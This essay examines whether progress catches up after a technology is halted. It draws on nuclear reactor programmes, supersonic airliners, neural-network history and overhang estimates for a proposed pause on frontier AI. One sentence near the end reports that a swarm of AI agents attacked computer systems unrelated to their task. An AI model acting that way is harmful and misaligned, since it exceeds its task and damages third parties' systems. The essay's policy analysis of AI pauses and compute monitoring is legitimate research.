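The 23 years since Concorde retired can be roughly divided by cause. For the first eleven, no company was seriously developing a full-size replacement, and a shortage of buyers explains this better than a shortage of engineers. Boom has been developing one since 2014, but even an experienced manufacturer would probably have needed ten years or more to develop a new airliner and engine. Boom has therefore lost, or will lose, perhaps a few years to relearning things that Concorde's builders knew. The effect of the overland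 ban is harder to separate, since the ban reduced demand and also removed the reward for solving the noise problem. If regulators had set a noise limit in the 1990s instead of keeping a speed limit, companies might have started on quiet designs much earlier.

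## Reactor designs dropped in one country and revived in another

Two types of nuclear reactor let us compare a country that dropped a technology with one that kept or revived it. We can't make this comparison for supersonic airliners because every country that built them gave them up. The United States dropped both molten salt reactors and sodium-cooled fast reactors. Russia kept running fast reactors, and China revived the molten salt design decades later with the help of American reports.

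### How the two designs work

Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel and to slow down neutrons, the particles that split uranium atoms. Slower neutrons are better at splitting uranium-235, a scarce form of uranium. The fuel is solid, usually ceramic pellets inside metal tubes. The most common type of reactor keeps the water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure, inside a thick steel vessel, so that it stays liquid at about 300°C.

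A molten salt reactor dissolves its fuel in a hot liquid salt, which also carries the heat. The salt stays liquid at 650°C without high pressure, and operators can add fuel or extract waste without taking the reactor apart. If the reactor overheats or loses power, a plug of frozen salt melts and the fuel drains into tanks where the reaction stops. But the fuel also flows through the pumps, pipes and heat exchangers, which makes them intensely radioactive, and the salt can corrode them.

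A sodium-cooled fast reactor uses solid fuel and is cooled by liquid sodium instead of water. Sodium hardly slows neutrons, and fast neutrons are good at turning uranium-238, which makes up more than 99% of natural uranium, into plutonium that can serve as fuel. Sodium also works at low pressure, but it burns in air and reacts violently with water.

Both designs appealed to governments that expected uranium to run short, because both might breed fuel. A breeder has a conversion ratio above 1, meaning it makes more than one new fuel atom for each one it uses up. Fast reactors breed fuel from uranium-238, while most molten salt designs would breed it from thorium, which turns into uranium-233 when it absorbs neutrons.

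### The Oak Ridge experiment

Molten salt reactors began as engines for the nuclear-powered aircraft that the United States later abandoned. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran a small one for several days in 1954. When interest in the aircraft faded, the laboratory's director, Alvin Weinberg, hired H. G. MacPherson to adapt the design for power stations. In *The Molten Salt Reactor Adventure*, MacPherson (1985) recalls that he heard a rumour that an official would fund some "quick and dirty" experiments, wrote a proposal that night, and his team got permission for a test reactor.

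The Molten Salt Reactor Experiment first sustained a chain reaction in June 1965. It was designed to produce 10 megawatts of heat but reached only 8, because the designers had miscalculated how well the salt would transfer heat. After early troubles, it ran at full power for most of the 15 months from December 1966. *Experience with the Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment*, written by its operators Haubenreich and Engel in 1969, concluded that the reactor had met its goal of demonstrating reliability.

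The staff then removed the uranium from the salt in four days and replaced it with uranium-233 that another reactor had made from thorium. According to ORNL's history *Time Warp*, the molten-salt reactor became the first reactor to run on that fuel in October 1968. It shut down for good in December 1969 after operating for more than 13,000 hours, about a third of the time since its first chain reaction. That share would be poor for a power station, but some of the stops were planned and the reactor never had to generate electricity.

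The experiment also exposed three faults. Helium built up in the nickel alloy that held the salt, making the alloy brittle. Tellurium, a waste product of fission, caused tiny cracks in the pipes. The reactor also produced tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that leaks through hot metal. Over the next few years Oak Ridge found remedies for all three, including a modified alloy and a change in the salt's chemistry, but never tried them together in a reactor.

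By then the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American reactor research, had committed itself to sodium-cooled breeders. In 1972 Oak Ridge asked for $350 million over eleven years to build a larger molten salt reactor. The sodium programme would soon be spending about $400 million a year. The commission refused the request. It ordered the molten salt work to stop in January 1973, then reinstated it a year later. The government ended it for good in 1976 "for budgetary reasons".

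MacPherson blamed politics for the decision to drop the molten salt reactor, saying that the sodium programme had contracts in many states while hardly anyone outside Oak Ridge understood molten salt. He was an advocate of the design, but the budgets support his account. The commission also had technical grounds, which it set out in a 1972 evaluation. Oak Ridge had not yet dealt with the tritium and cracking problems at that point, and MacPherson did not believe that anyone in government reconsidered the evaluation afterwards.

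### What survived the closure

The written knowledge survived almost intact. MacPherson called the technology "exceedingly well documented", and the programme left 36 periodic progress reports as well as its design studies. From 2006 anyone could read digitised copies online, according to the encyclopedia article *TMSR (Chinese reactor project)*. Some people stayed too, including J. R. Engel, who had written about running the experiment in 1969 and was the lead author of a new Oak Ridge design study in 1980.

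Oak Ridge also kept some of the experiment's original coolant, a mixture of lithium and beryllium fluoride salts called FLiBe, for more than half a century. In September 2026 the Department of Energy finished shipping over 4,700 pounds of it to Natura Resources, a company that plans to use it in a test reactor in Texas (Department of Energy, 2026).

The ability to make the molten salt coolant FLiBe in quantity had lapsed by 2018. When the American company Kairos Power set up a team to produce it that year, no supplier could provide the amounts the company needed. The company's *Producing a 1960s Molten Salt Coolant for 21st Century Reactors* describes how the team started from the Oak Ridge papers, which gave the right proportions and purity, and made batches of up to 50 kilograms in a laboratory. The team then opened a pilot plant in 2022, where salt plugged the pipes and the valves leaked.

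The plant's first 2,000-kilogram batch of salt took six months. By the end of the campaign, after about 14 tonnes, a batch took 20 days. If every batch was the same size, the time per batch fell to about a ninth over seven batches. A 20% learning curve, in which the time falls by 20% each time total output doubles, would have cut it only by about half. Most of the first six months probably went on start-up faults, which a team that had made the salt before might have avoided. Kairos solved the leaks with freeze valves, which close a pipe by letting the salt in it solidify. Oak Ridge had used freeze valves in the 1960s, but Kairos learned that it needed them from its own leaks, even though it had the Oak Ridge reports.

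Kairos took about five years to go from its first team to producing salt in industrial quantities, and that salt was not yet fit for a reactor. Reactor salt needs lithium that is more than 99.99% lithium-7, because the other natural form, lithium-6, absorbs neutrons and makes tritium. The United States has no commercial source of enriched lithium, which comes mainly from China and Russia. Kairos has developed its own enrichment process and in October 2024 began building a plant to use it.

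Kairos had to recover only part of what Oak Ridge knew. Its reactors use the salt only as a coolant and keep the fuel in solid, coated particles, so it could accept less pure salt and replace Oak Ridge's special alloy with ordinary stainless steel. A company that dissolves its fuel in the salt has a harder task. ANS's *ORNL completes challenging molten salt property measurements* reports that Oak Ridge scientists were still measuring basic properties of uranium-bearing salts in 2026 because developers need the figures for their computer models.

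### China's successor

World Nuclear News' *Chinese molten-salt reactor cleared for start up* reports that the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched a molten salt programme in January 2011 with a budget of 3 billion yuan, then about $450 million. The Shanghai Institute of Applied Physics led it. The table compares the programme's small reactor in the Gansu desert with the one at Oak Ridge.

| Step | Oak Ridge | Gansu |
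|---|---|---|
| Programme began | 1956, after about six years of aircraft work | January 2011 |
| Construction began | Early 1962 | September 2018 |
| First chain reaction | June 1965 | October 2023 |
| Full power | Mid-1966 (8 megawatts of heat) | June 2024 (2 megawatts of heat) |
| Thorium | Ran on uranium-233 made elsewhere, 1968 | Thorium added to the salt, October 2024 |
| Programme start to full power | About 10 years | Over 13 years |

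The programme's leaders have openly acknowledged building on Oak Ridge's work. In April 2025, the chief scientist, Xu Hongjie, told colleagues that the United States had left its research public for a suitable successor, and added, "We were that successor" (Live Science). The website Energy from Thorium (2025), which promotes thorium reactors, describes the Chinese reactor as nearly identical to the American one and suggests that even the building may have the same floor plan.

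The Shanghai institute also had personal contact with Oak Ridge. The two began working together in December 2011, according to Physics Today (2015), and Xu attended a workshop in Tennessee for the experiment's fiftieth anniversary. Earlier that year, Fortune (2015) reported that the Department of Energy planned a ten-year agreement to help China build a molten salt reactor. But China had launched its programme almost a year before the cooperation began. By 2011 most of the engineers who had run the 1960s reactor were retired or dead, so the visits can have passed on only part of what they knew.

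Much of the work went into things that the programme could not get from a report. In 2016 the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that the programme had developed, among other things, a way to separate lithium-7, methods for making and testing very pure salt, a nickel alloy that Chinese factories could produce and weld in bulk, dense reactor graphite, and pumps, heat exchangers and flow meters for hot salt. Oak Ridge had once had an equivalent of nearly all of these. The Soviet bomb designers also had to redo work that they already had written records of.

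Some of the work was new. Oak Ridge had planned to put thorium in its reactor's salt but never did, so the Shanghai institute had to learn how to prepare thorium fuel salt and control the oxygen in it. China Daily's *China achieves 1st thorium-to-uranium fuel conversion in molten salt reactor* reports that nearly 100 Chinese institutions and companies took part and that more than 90% of the reactor's components were made in China.

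The programme ran late despite having 700 engineers. In 2015 it planned to have the small reactor and a larger solid-fuel one by 2020, and to reach commercial use by 2030. It now plans a 10-megawatt research reactor and, by about 2035, a 100-megawatt demonstration plant, according to the Taiwanese news report *大陸發展下一代核電 全球首座釷基熔鹽實驗堆 2035年前拚百MW示範發電* (蕃新聞, October 2026). The report names corrosion over decades of service as the main unsolved problem. Its claim that the Gansu reactor generated electricity in December 2023 is doubtful, because China Daily's list of milestones omits this and the reactor reached full power only six months later.

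In November 2025 the institute announced that thorium in the reactor had turned into uranium. World Nuclear News' *Chinese molten salt reactor achieves conversion of thorium-uranium fuel* gives a conversion ratio of about 0.1, meaning the reactor makes roughly one new fuel atom for every ten it consumes. Its operation has confirmed the chemistry and physics of the thorium cycle, but it is far from breeding (making more fuel than it consumes), the goal of much of the American programme.

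China picked up published work 35 years after the country that produced it had stopped, and did so with that country's help. This history doesn't quite fit any of the usual forms of relocation, because no scientist or company moved to escape a restriction.

### Fast reactors in three countries

The United States funded the sodium-cooled breeder over the molten salt reactor, but in 1983 Congress cut off money for the main demonstration plant, at Clinch River in Tennessee. Research continued at EBR-II, a smaller reactor in Idaho that had run since 1964 and supplied about 20 megawatts of electricity. In April 1986 its operators disabled the automatic shutdown and switched off the main coolant pumps at full power. As the core heated up, it expanded, more neutrons escaped, and the chain reaction died away without damage.

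Argonne National Laboratory, which ran EBR-II, made it the basis of a larger project, the Integral Fast Reactor, which would have used metal fuel and recycled it on the same site. The Clinton administration and Congress ended the project in 1994. Opponents saw no need for a breeder while uranium was cheap and feared that recycling would spread technology for extracting plutonium. Supporters replied that the recycling method never produced plutonium pure enough to make a weapon easily, and that ending the project early would save little money.

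France went further than the United States before it stopped. Its Phénix reactor supplied power from 1973 to 2009. The much larger 1,200-megawatt Superphénix joined the grid in 1986 but ran normally for only about four and a half of the next eleven years. A sodium leak and other faults kept it offline for part of the remaining time, and legal and political disputes kept it offline for longer. In 1997, just after the reactor's best year, a new government that included the Greens announced that it would be closed.

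French engineers began designing a successor, ASTRID, in 2010, while many people who had worked on Phénix were still available. The French atomic energy commission halted the project in 2019 after spending more than €700 million, saying it did not expect to need such reactors before the second half of the century. France therefore stopped for a second time while most of the necessary skills were still available.

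Russia's fast-reactor construction was interrupted, although the country is often said to have kept building. The Soviet Union started the BN-600 in the Urals in 1980 and began work on a bigger version, the BN-800, a few years later. Construction stopped after the 1986 Chernobyl accident and the Soviet collapse, and resumed in earnest only in 2006. The BN-800 reached its first chain reaction in 2014 and entered commercial service in 2016. The BN-600 kept running throughout, so its crews still handled sodium every day, its suppliers still made fuel and parts, and the institute that had designed it stayed in business.

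### The American restart

TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, is building a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor called Natrium in Kemmerer, Wyoming. Its design draws on EBR-II's metal fuel and on a reactor that General Electric kept developing on paper after the Idaho programme closed. The federal government chose Natrium for a large grant in 2020.

TerraPower's subsidiary applied for a construction permit in March 2024, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026) approved it on 4 March 2026. It was the first permit in more than 40 years for a commercial reactor not cooled by ordinary water, according to Power Magazine's *A Historic First*. The company officially started construction in April. It will need a separate licence to operate the reactor.

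In September the lead contractor, Bechtel, withdrew from the next phase, and TerraPower said it would seek new bids. World Nuclear News' *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (2026) reports that Bechtel will still finish a facility for testing and loading the sodium, and that TerraPower has chosen 12 equipment suppliers. TerraPower still aims to start service in 2031, according to Bleizeffer's *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project* (2026). The company has not yet shown that it can replace Bechtel without losing time.

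Two American test reactors would use fuel dissolved in salt. One, Natura's at Abilene Christian University in Texas, would produce 1 megawatt of heat, an eighth of what Oak Ridge's reactor achieved. The university told the NRC in 2020 that it would apply for a permit and received one in 2024. Natura has since joined a pilot programme in which the Department of Energy, not the NRC, authorises test reactors. World Nuclear News' *Molten salt reactor gets US safety design approval* (2026) reports that the department approved the first step in that process in July 2026 and that Natura ran a salt loop without nuclear fuel for 1,000 hours. The trade publication Enlit reports that the building is complete and the company is buying equipment.

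The second is the Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment in Idaho, which the utility Southern Company is developing with Idaho National Laboratory and others. They aim for a first chain reaction in 2027, and in October the Department of Energy approved more money to speed up the final stage, according to World Nuclear News' *US DOE funding to accelerate molten salt reactor development* (2026). Whether they meet the 2027 target may depend on how quickly the fuel is made. Nuclear News' *INL makes first fuel for Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment* (2025) reports that the reactor needs 72 to 75 batches of fuel salt. The laboratory delivered the first in September 2025 and planned only four more by the following March. Because this reactor uses chloride salt and fast neutrons, its builders are developing a technology that Oak Ridge never had.

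### How much of the time is relearning

It is hard to say exactly how long these reactor designs took to restore, because the new reactors differ from the old ones in size, fuel or country. The time from a serious restart to a working reactor gives a rough measure. The table breaks down the wait by cause, but the stages overlap, so their durations cannot simply be added up.

| Restart | Start to operation | Skills and equipment | Licensing | Fuel and salt | Money |
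|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gansu, molten salt | 2011 to 2024, 13 years | Alloy, graphite, pumps, trained staff | About two years after the reported end of construction | Lithium-7 and thorium salt developed from scratch | Secure state funding |
| Texas, molten salt | 2020 to an unknown date | Salt loop tested, reactor equipment on order | Permit in 2024, second process under way | Coolant salt from the 1960s | Mostly private |
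| Natrium, sodium | 2020 to 2031, if on time | Sodium facility, new suppliers | Two years for the construction permit | At least two years' delay | Federal grant and private investors |
| BN-800, sodium | 2006 to 2016, 10 years | Largely intact | Not the main cause | Full plutonium fuel load only in 2022 | Main cause of the long earlier halt |
| ASTRID, sodium | 2010, stopped in 2019 | Partly intact | Never reached | Plutonium available | Withdrawn |

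In China, relearning took at most seven and a half years, the time between the start of the programme and the start of construction. It probably took less, because the institute was also doing new research and chose a site only in 2017. World Nuclear News reports that builders finished in August 2021, ahead of the original 2024 schedule, and that the operating licence came in June 2023. Approvals and commissioning therefore took nearly two years, about a third of the planned construction period.

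 Some of that wait would have come with any first reactor of its kind.

TerraPower spent about four years designing Natrium before applying for its permit, then two on licensing, and has allowed five for construction. It first aimed to finish in 2028. In 2022 it announced a delay of at least two years because the reactor's fuel, uranium enriched to nearly 20%, was commercially available only from Russia, and the company would no longer buy from Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Fuel supply explains most of the slip from 2028 to 2031.

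Russia had a design, a site and an experienced operator for the BN-800, but still took ten years from resuming construction to commercial service. Natrium's planned schedule is only slightly longer, at eleven years. An ordinary water-cooled reactor can take even longer in the United States, where the owners of Vogtle 3 in Georgia applied for a licence in 2008 and began commercial operation in 2023. If Natrium meets its planned date, relearning how to work with sodium therefore probably adds a few years, and much of that work can be done during licensing. The broader American loss of practice in building reactors of any kind may cause as much delay.

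### Whether the designs would have succeeded

Enthusiasts often argue that molten salt reactors would be common today if the US government had not cancelled them. Oak Ridge's 1972 plan would have produced a demonstration reactor in about 1983, and China hopes to have one by 2035, about 50 years later. Relearning the technology has never taken anyone nearly that long, and nearly all of the lag comes from decades in which nobody tried.

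That figure assumes that Oak Ridge would have kept to its schedule and that the larger reactor would have worked. Private studies at the time were encouraging. A group of 15 utilities and five large industrial firms, led by the engineering company Ebasco, concluded in 1971 that the technology was ready for a demonstration plant. A detailed 1970 estimate put the cost of a molten salt plant within 1% of that of a water-cooled one. But MacPherson conceded that only building a plant could confirm the estimate, that large components were at a "primitive" stage, and that further work would bring difficulties whose size nobody could yet estimate.

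The physicist M. V. Ramana, a critic of the technology, points out that all molten salt reactors derive in some way from the Oak Ridge experiment (Ramana 2022). The case for these reactors thus rested for half a century on one small reactor that ran for four years and made no electricity. It could not show whether pipes would last for decades, or whether workers could affordably repair equipment too radioactive to approach. A breeder would also have needed a chemical plant beside it to clean the fuel. In 1994 Oak Ridge found that radiation had released fluorine from the experiment's stored fuel salt, and that the fluorine had carried uranium into the pipework and filters. The clean-up took years.

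The evidence on fast reactors is better, because Russia kept developing them. Its engineers coped with the sodium coolant. The BN-600 had 27 leaks by 1997, about half of which caused fires, but it has now run for more than 45 years. Yet Russia has only two fast reactors supplying power, and nearly all the other reactors it has built at home or sold abroad since 1980 are water-cooled. A fast reactor costs more to build, and the fuel it saves has never been expensive enough to make up the difference. Japan's Monju reactor did worse. It had a sodium fire in 1995, a few months after joining the grid, and hardly ran again before the government gave it up in 2016.

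By halting their programs, the United States and France therefore seem to have lost a working technology, but probably not a commercially successful one. Molten salt reactors might have done better, since they avoid sodium fires and the manufacture of solid fuel, but no country persisted long enough to find out. They would still have faced the same market, in which electricity demand grew much more slowly after the 1970s than planners had expected. MacPherson himself thought in 1985 that nobody would need a breeder before 2035. If a demonstration reactor had been finished in 1983, the design would have gone on sale while American utilities were cancelling the water-cooled reactors they had already ordered.

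## Whether progress catches up after a halt

When China restarted molten salt research, its engineers had far better computers than Oak Ridge had in the 1960s, yet they took longer to reach full power. Some critics of an AI pause predict that frontier AI would instead leap forward once the pause ended, because faster chips and better methods would have built up in the meantime. Writers on AI call this unused potential an overhang.

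A sudden jump in capability after a halt would shrink the lag, making the halt less useful to anyone who wanted a lasting delay. The jump might also be more dangerous than steady progress, because safety researchers would have less time to study each new level of capability before the next.

### How a halt can store up progress

Developers produce a frontier model in a training run, a long computation that sets the model's parameters. In the simplest account of overhang, the result depends on the run's computing power, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, *A*. Hernandez and Brown observed in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the two kinds of gain multiply. Between 2012 and 2019, better algorithms cut the computation needed to match a well-known image classifier by a factor of 44. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have become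 11 times as efficient over the same period, for a combined gain of nearly 500-fold.

Suppose available computing power grows by a factor of *c* each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of *a*. If a government stops large training runs for *H* years but chips and algorithms keep improving, the first large run after the halt can have up to (*c* × *a*)^*H* times the effective computing power of the last one before it. If the government also stops work on chips and algorithms, there is no such jump, and capability stays *H* years behind where it would have been.

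Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate *a* in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models on a single capability scale, using scores from 38 benchmarks, and found that the computation needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year. This estimate includes the effects of better training data as well as better algorithms. For *c*, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Our latest work* (November 2026) that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. That figure measures installed capacity, so it reflects both purchases of more chips and improvements in the chips themselves.

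With these values, a one-year halt on large runs alone would allow effective computing to jump about 16-fold (2.6 × 6). A two-year halt would allow a jump of about 240-fold.

But a model trained with 16 times the effective computing is not 16 times as capable. In the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted,

capability = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

where *F* is the computation used in training, *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms, and *k* is about 0.17. On this scale, the best models had been gaining about 0.55 points a year. The table uses the equation to estimate how far behind a field would be after a one-year halt, not counting the months that the first new run would take.

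| What keeps improving during the halt | Jump in effective computing | Points gained | Remaining lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms | 15.6 times | 0.46 | About 2 months |
| Algorithms only | 6 times | 0.30 | About 5 months |
| Chips only | 2.6 times | 0.16 | 8–9 months |
| Neither | None | 0 | 12 months |

Some lag remains even in the first row because developers had been expanding their largest runs faster than total capacity grew. If the equation is right, those runs grew about 4.5-fold a year.

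The estimate of *a* is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Measured in capability points, algorithms alone could recover between a fifth and nine-tenths of the missed year's progress.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, puts the yearly gain at 16- to 60-fold, compared with about threefold in an older study. A reader of the essay's LessWrong version replied that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of computing to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models could easily match them with much less. If the reader is right, the estimate may be too high for progress after a halt, when the leading developers would be improving on their own efficient methods.

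### Why the jump may be smaller

The model assumes that an algorithm works as well in a huge run as it did in small tests, which nobody could check during a halt on large runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithms help little in small runs but a lot in big ones. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, is an example. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, its advantage over the older type of network grew as runs got bigger. If a halt had been in force when it appeared in 2017, researchers might have underrated it.

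Small experiments do seem to show slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) retrained models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 operations per run. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 1.9-fold a year, far below sixfold. The comparison is rough because Patel and Han left out companies' secret methods and everything developers do to a model after its initial training.

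The jump could also be bigger because some algorithms help more at larger scales. If chips kept improving during the halt, the first training runs afterward would be larger than any before and would benefit most from these algorithms. Developers would face a wider range of outcomes, and some of the first runs would probably fail.

Lost practice should matter less if the halt is short. A team that spent a year training smaller models would keep about 88% of its experience if it forgot at the rate Benkard estimated for Lockheed and if that work gave it 70% as much experience as large runs. On a 20% learning curve, its costs would rise by 4%, which is trivial compared with a 16-fold jump. A halt long or uncertain enough to make people leave the field would do more harm.

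The most doubtful assumption is that chips would keep improving at the same pace during a halt, because companies build chip factories and data centres to meet the demand they expect. If a halt cut the growth of computing capacity from 2.6-fold to 1.6-fold a year, the one-year jump would be about 10-fold and the remaining lag nearly four months. How far demand would fall depends on what the halt covers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, including what it used to serve customers. Most buyers could therefore keep using their chips during a halt on frontier training. But many are investing because they expect better models, and a halt might change their plans.

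### A search for overhang in other technologies

In 2023 AI Impacts looked for past cases of a technology catching up after a halt. To qualify, a technology had to have been improving along a clear trend, stopped for an outside reason such as a war or a ban, and then grown unusually fast until it returned to the trend. The fast growth also had to come from an important input that had kept improving during the halt, as chips might during an AI pause.

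AI Impacts required each halt to have an outside cause because technologies often stall when engineers run out of ideas. A later breakthrough can produce a sudden spurt, but that is little evidence of what happens when a government stops a field that could have kept advancing.

The study drew on a database of 135 performance curves, mostly costs and production volumes, and on 21 case studies of technological records. In several hundred graphs, AI Impacts found one partial example of progress catching up after a halt, the land speed record. Record-setting stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, and speeds did not rise much again until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and record speeds rose sharply for two years but did not quite reach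 the old trend before progress stopped again.

Two other graphs showed progress pausing and then catching up, but not because work had been halted. Optical cable capacity followed this pattern because one generation of the technology needed three improvements at once. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts as physicists exhausted one design and invented another. AI Impacts also considered alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general became more efficient, but found no usable data on production costs.

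One paper concluded that overhang, in which progress catches up quickly after a halt, is uncommon and should not be the default expectation for AI. It suggested that temporary bans tend to persist or leave stricter rules behind, that investors and talented people move elsewhere, and that progress on an input slows when it loses a large customer. Supersonic airliners and molten salt reactors fit this conclusion, since neither caught up quickly.

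The AI Impacts study is weaker evidence than its several hundred graphs might suggest, because it did not report how many of them contained an outside interruption. If only a handful did, the search could not show that overhang is rare after such interruptions. Its method could also miss fields that have no performance curve, such as recombinant DNA research, which resumed with better tools than it had when it paused.

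AI's inputs also improve faster than those of most of these technologies. If an input improves by 5% a year, it will be 28% better after a five-year ban, a gain that would be hard to see on a graph of records. At 2.6-fold a year, the gain over the same period would be more than 100-fold.

One reader proposed warships as a better example. A treaty limited the major navies from 1922 to 1936, while aircraft kept improving, and the United States then built dozens of aircraft carriers during the Second World War. Another reader answered that the country would have built far fewer without the war. A surge after a halt may therefore come from new demand. AI Impacts examined naval tonnage figures and found a possible overhang for the American fleet, but some of the figures seemed wrong by a factor of ten.

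### Neural networks after 1969

AI research has also had a long interruption. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell built the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections cannot learn some simple tasks, such as telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can learn this, but nobody had a good way to train them, and Minsky and Papert doubted that anyone would find one.

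Many researchers took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people involved and argued that this conclusion went well beyond what the mathematics showed. It prevailed partly because a rival approach, in which programmers give computers explicit rules and symbols, was better funded and more closely tied to the new digital computers.

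By AI Impacts' standard, then, the cause was only partly external. The decline had also begun before the book. By the mid-1960s, a leading group at the Stanford Research Institute was moving to the rival approach, and another at Stanford University was turning to signal processing. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Minsky and Papert later defended themselves by saying that work had already slowed for lack of new results. Their defence is self-interested, but it fits these dates. Olazaran started from the view that scientific disputes never end on technical grounds alone, so he was likely to give the technical obstacle less weight.

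Nobody banned the research, and scattered researchers continued it through the 1970s. They included Teuvo Kohonen, David Willshaw and Geoffrey Hinton in Europe, Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan. Much of their work was closer to psychology and brain science than to building intelligent machines. The work preserved the relevant skills, but researchers often did not know that others were working on similar problems. Hinton and Anderson organised a meeting in California in 1979 to bring them together, and a research group formed in San Diego two years later.

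The revival depended on a method called back-propagation. When a network with several layers makes a mistake, the error at the output is easy to measure, but it is hard to tell how much each connection in the earlier layers contributed. Back-propagation calculates this by passing the error backwards through the network, so that training can adjust every connection to reduce the error. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in 1986.

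Others had the idea before them. Control engineers had used similar mathematics by the 1960s, and Paul Werbos worked out a version as a doctoral student at Harvard in the early 1970s. Werbos told Olazaran that he had taken it to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 as a way round the book's conclusions, and that Minsky was not interested. Minsky brought up the episode himself in a separate interview. Werbos published the method in his 1974 thesis but applied it to forecasting, so neural network researchers went another twelve years without it.

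Cheaper computing does not explain the timing of this revival well. Papert said that the demonstrations of the 1980s ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He was belittling the results, but he was right that the experiments were tiny. Terrence Sejnowski of the San Diego group estimated in 1987 that the cost of computing had been falling tenfold every five years. At that rate, a researcher in 1986 could buy about 2,500 times as much computing for the same money as in 1969, but the breakthrough used little of it.

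Computing power explains the later success much better. Neural networks struggled again in the late 1990s because they lacked data, were hard to train and, most of all, lacked computing power, according to *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018). They began to win decisively around 2012, when researchers trained them on graphics chips that the video game industry had paid to develop. An overhang had built up, but researchers could use it only once they had the right algorithm, enough data and much more computing power than in 1986. A one-year AI pause would begin with all of these in place. However, chip makers now depend on AI customers in a way they did not when games funded their progress.

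### What a limit on training runs would stop

Lawmakers use computing to decide which models to regulate because modern models need so much of it. California and New York both set the threshold for their frontier AI laws at 10^26 operations. A halt could use a similar limit, but the limit would stop less progress than it appears to if most progress comes from algorithms.

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to a Chinese report on the statement, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without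 exceeding that amount.

Other estimates also give algorithms the larger share. In the figures from Ho and colleagues, algorithms account for about 0.3 of the 0.55 points gained each year, or 55%. *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share at perhaps 60% or 80%.

A fixed limit on the size of training runs would therefore slow the frontier without stopping it. If *a* is 6, a run at the limit after one year would match what a run six times larger could have achieved at the start. Based on the figures from Ho and colleagues, progress would continue at a little over half its old speed. To keep capabilities constant, a government would have to cut the limit each year to a sixth of its previous level, from 10^26 operations to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. Many more organisations can afford runs of that size, so inspectors would have to monitor many more organisations.

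Kaplan's disclosure worried people who want countries to enforce agreements by monitoring large computing centres. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it "really bad news" for most such plans, because unmonitored centres might soon be big enough to train dangerous models. Commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so its largest may still have exceeded the limit.

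Limiting total computing would slow progress more than limiting single runs, because it would also restrict the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments and for generating training data. A limit on total computing would therefore lower *a* as well as *C*, which would leave less unused progress for the field to exploit when the halt ended. It is unknown how much a shortage of computing would lower *a*, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists this question among the field's big open problems.

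## What a pause on frontier AI would preserve, lose and displace

Since 2023, people have proposed several ways to slow frontier AI, including a limit on computing. Some proposals are for a pause, which would stop the largest training runs until a set date or until developers met some condition. Others are for pacing, which would let training continue but make developers wait at each step until their safeguards caught up.

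### From the 2023 letter to Anthropic's delay

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. No leading laboratory announced such a pause, and no government imposed one.

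*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for slowing automated AI research. The signers wanted the option to slow down later, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

One signatory, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed that companies take enough time to make each model safe, and that outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees confirm that they had. He considered this urgent because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their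 task.

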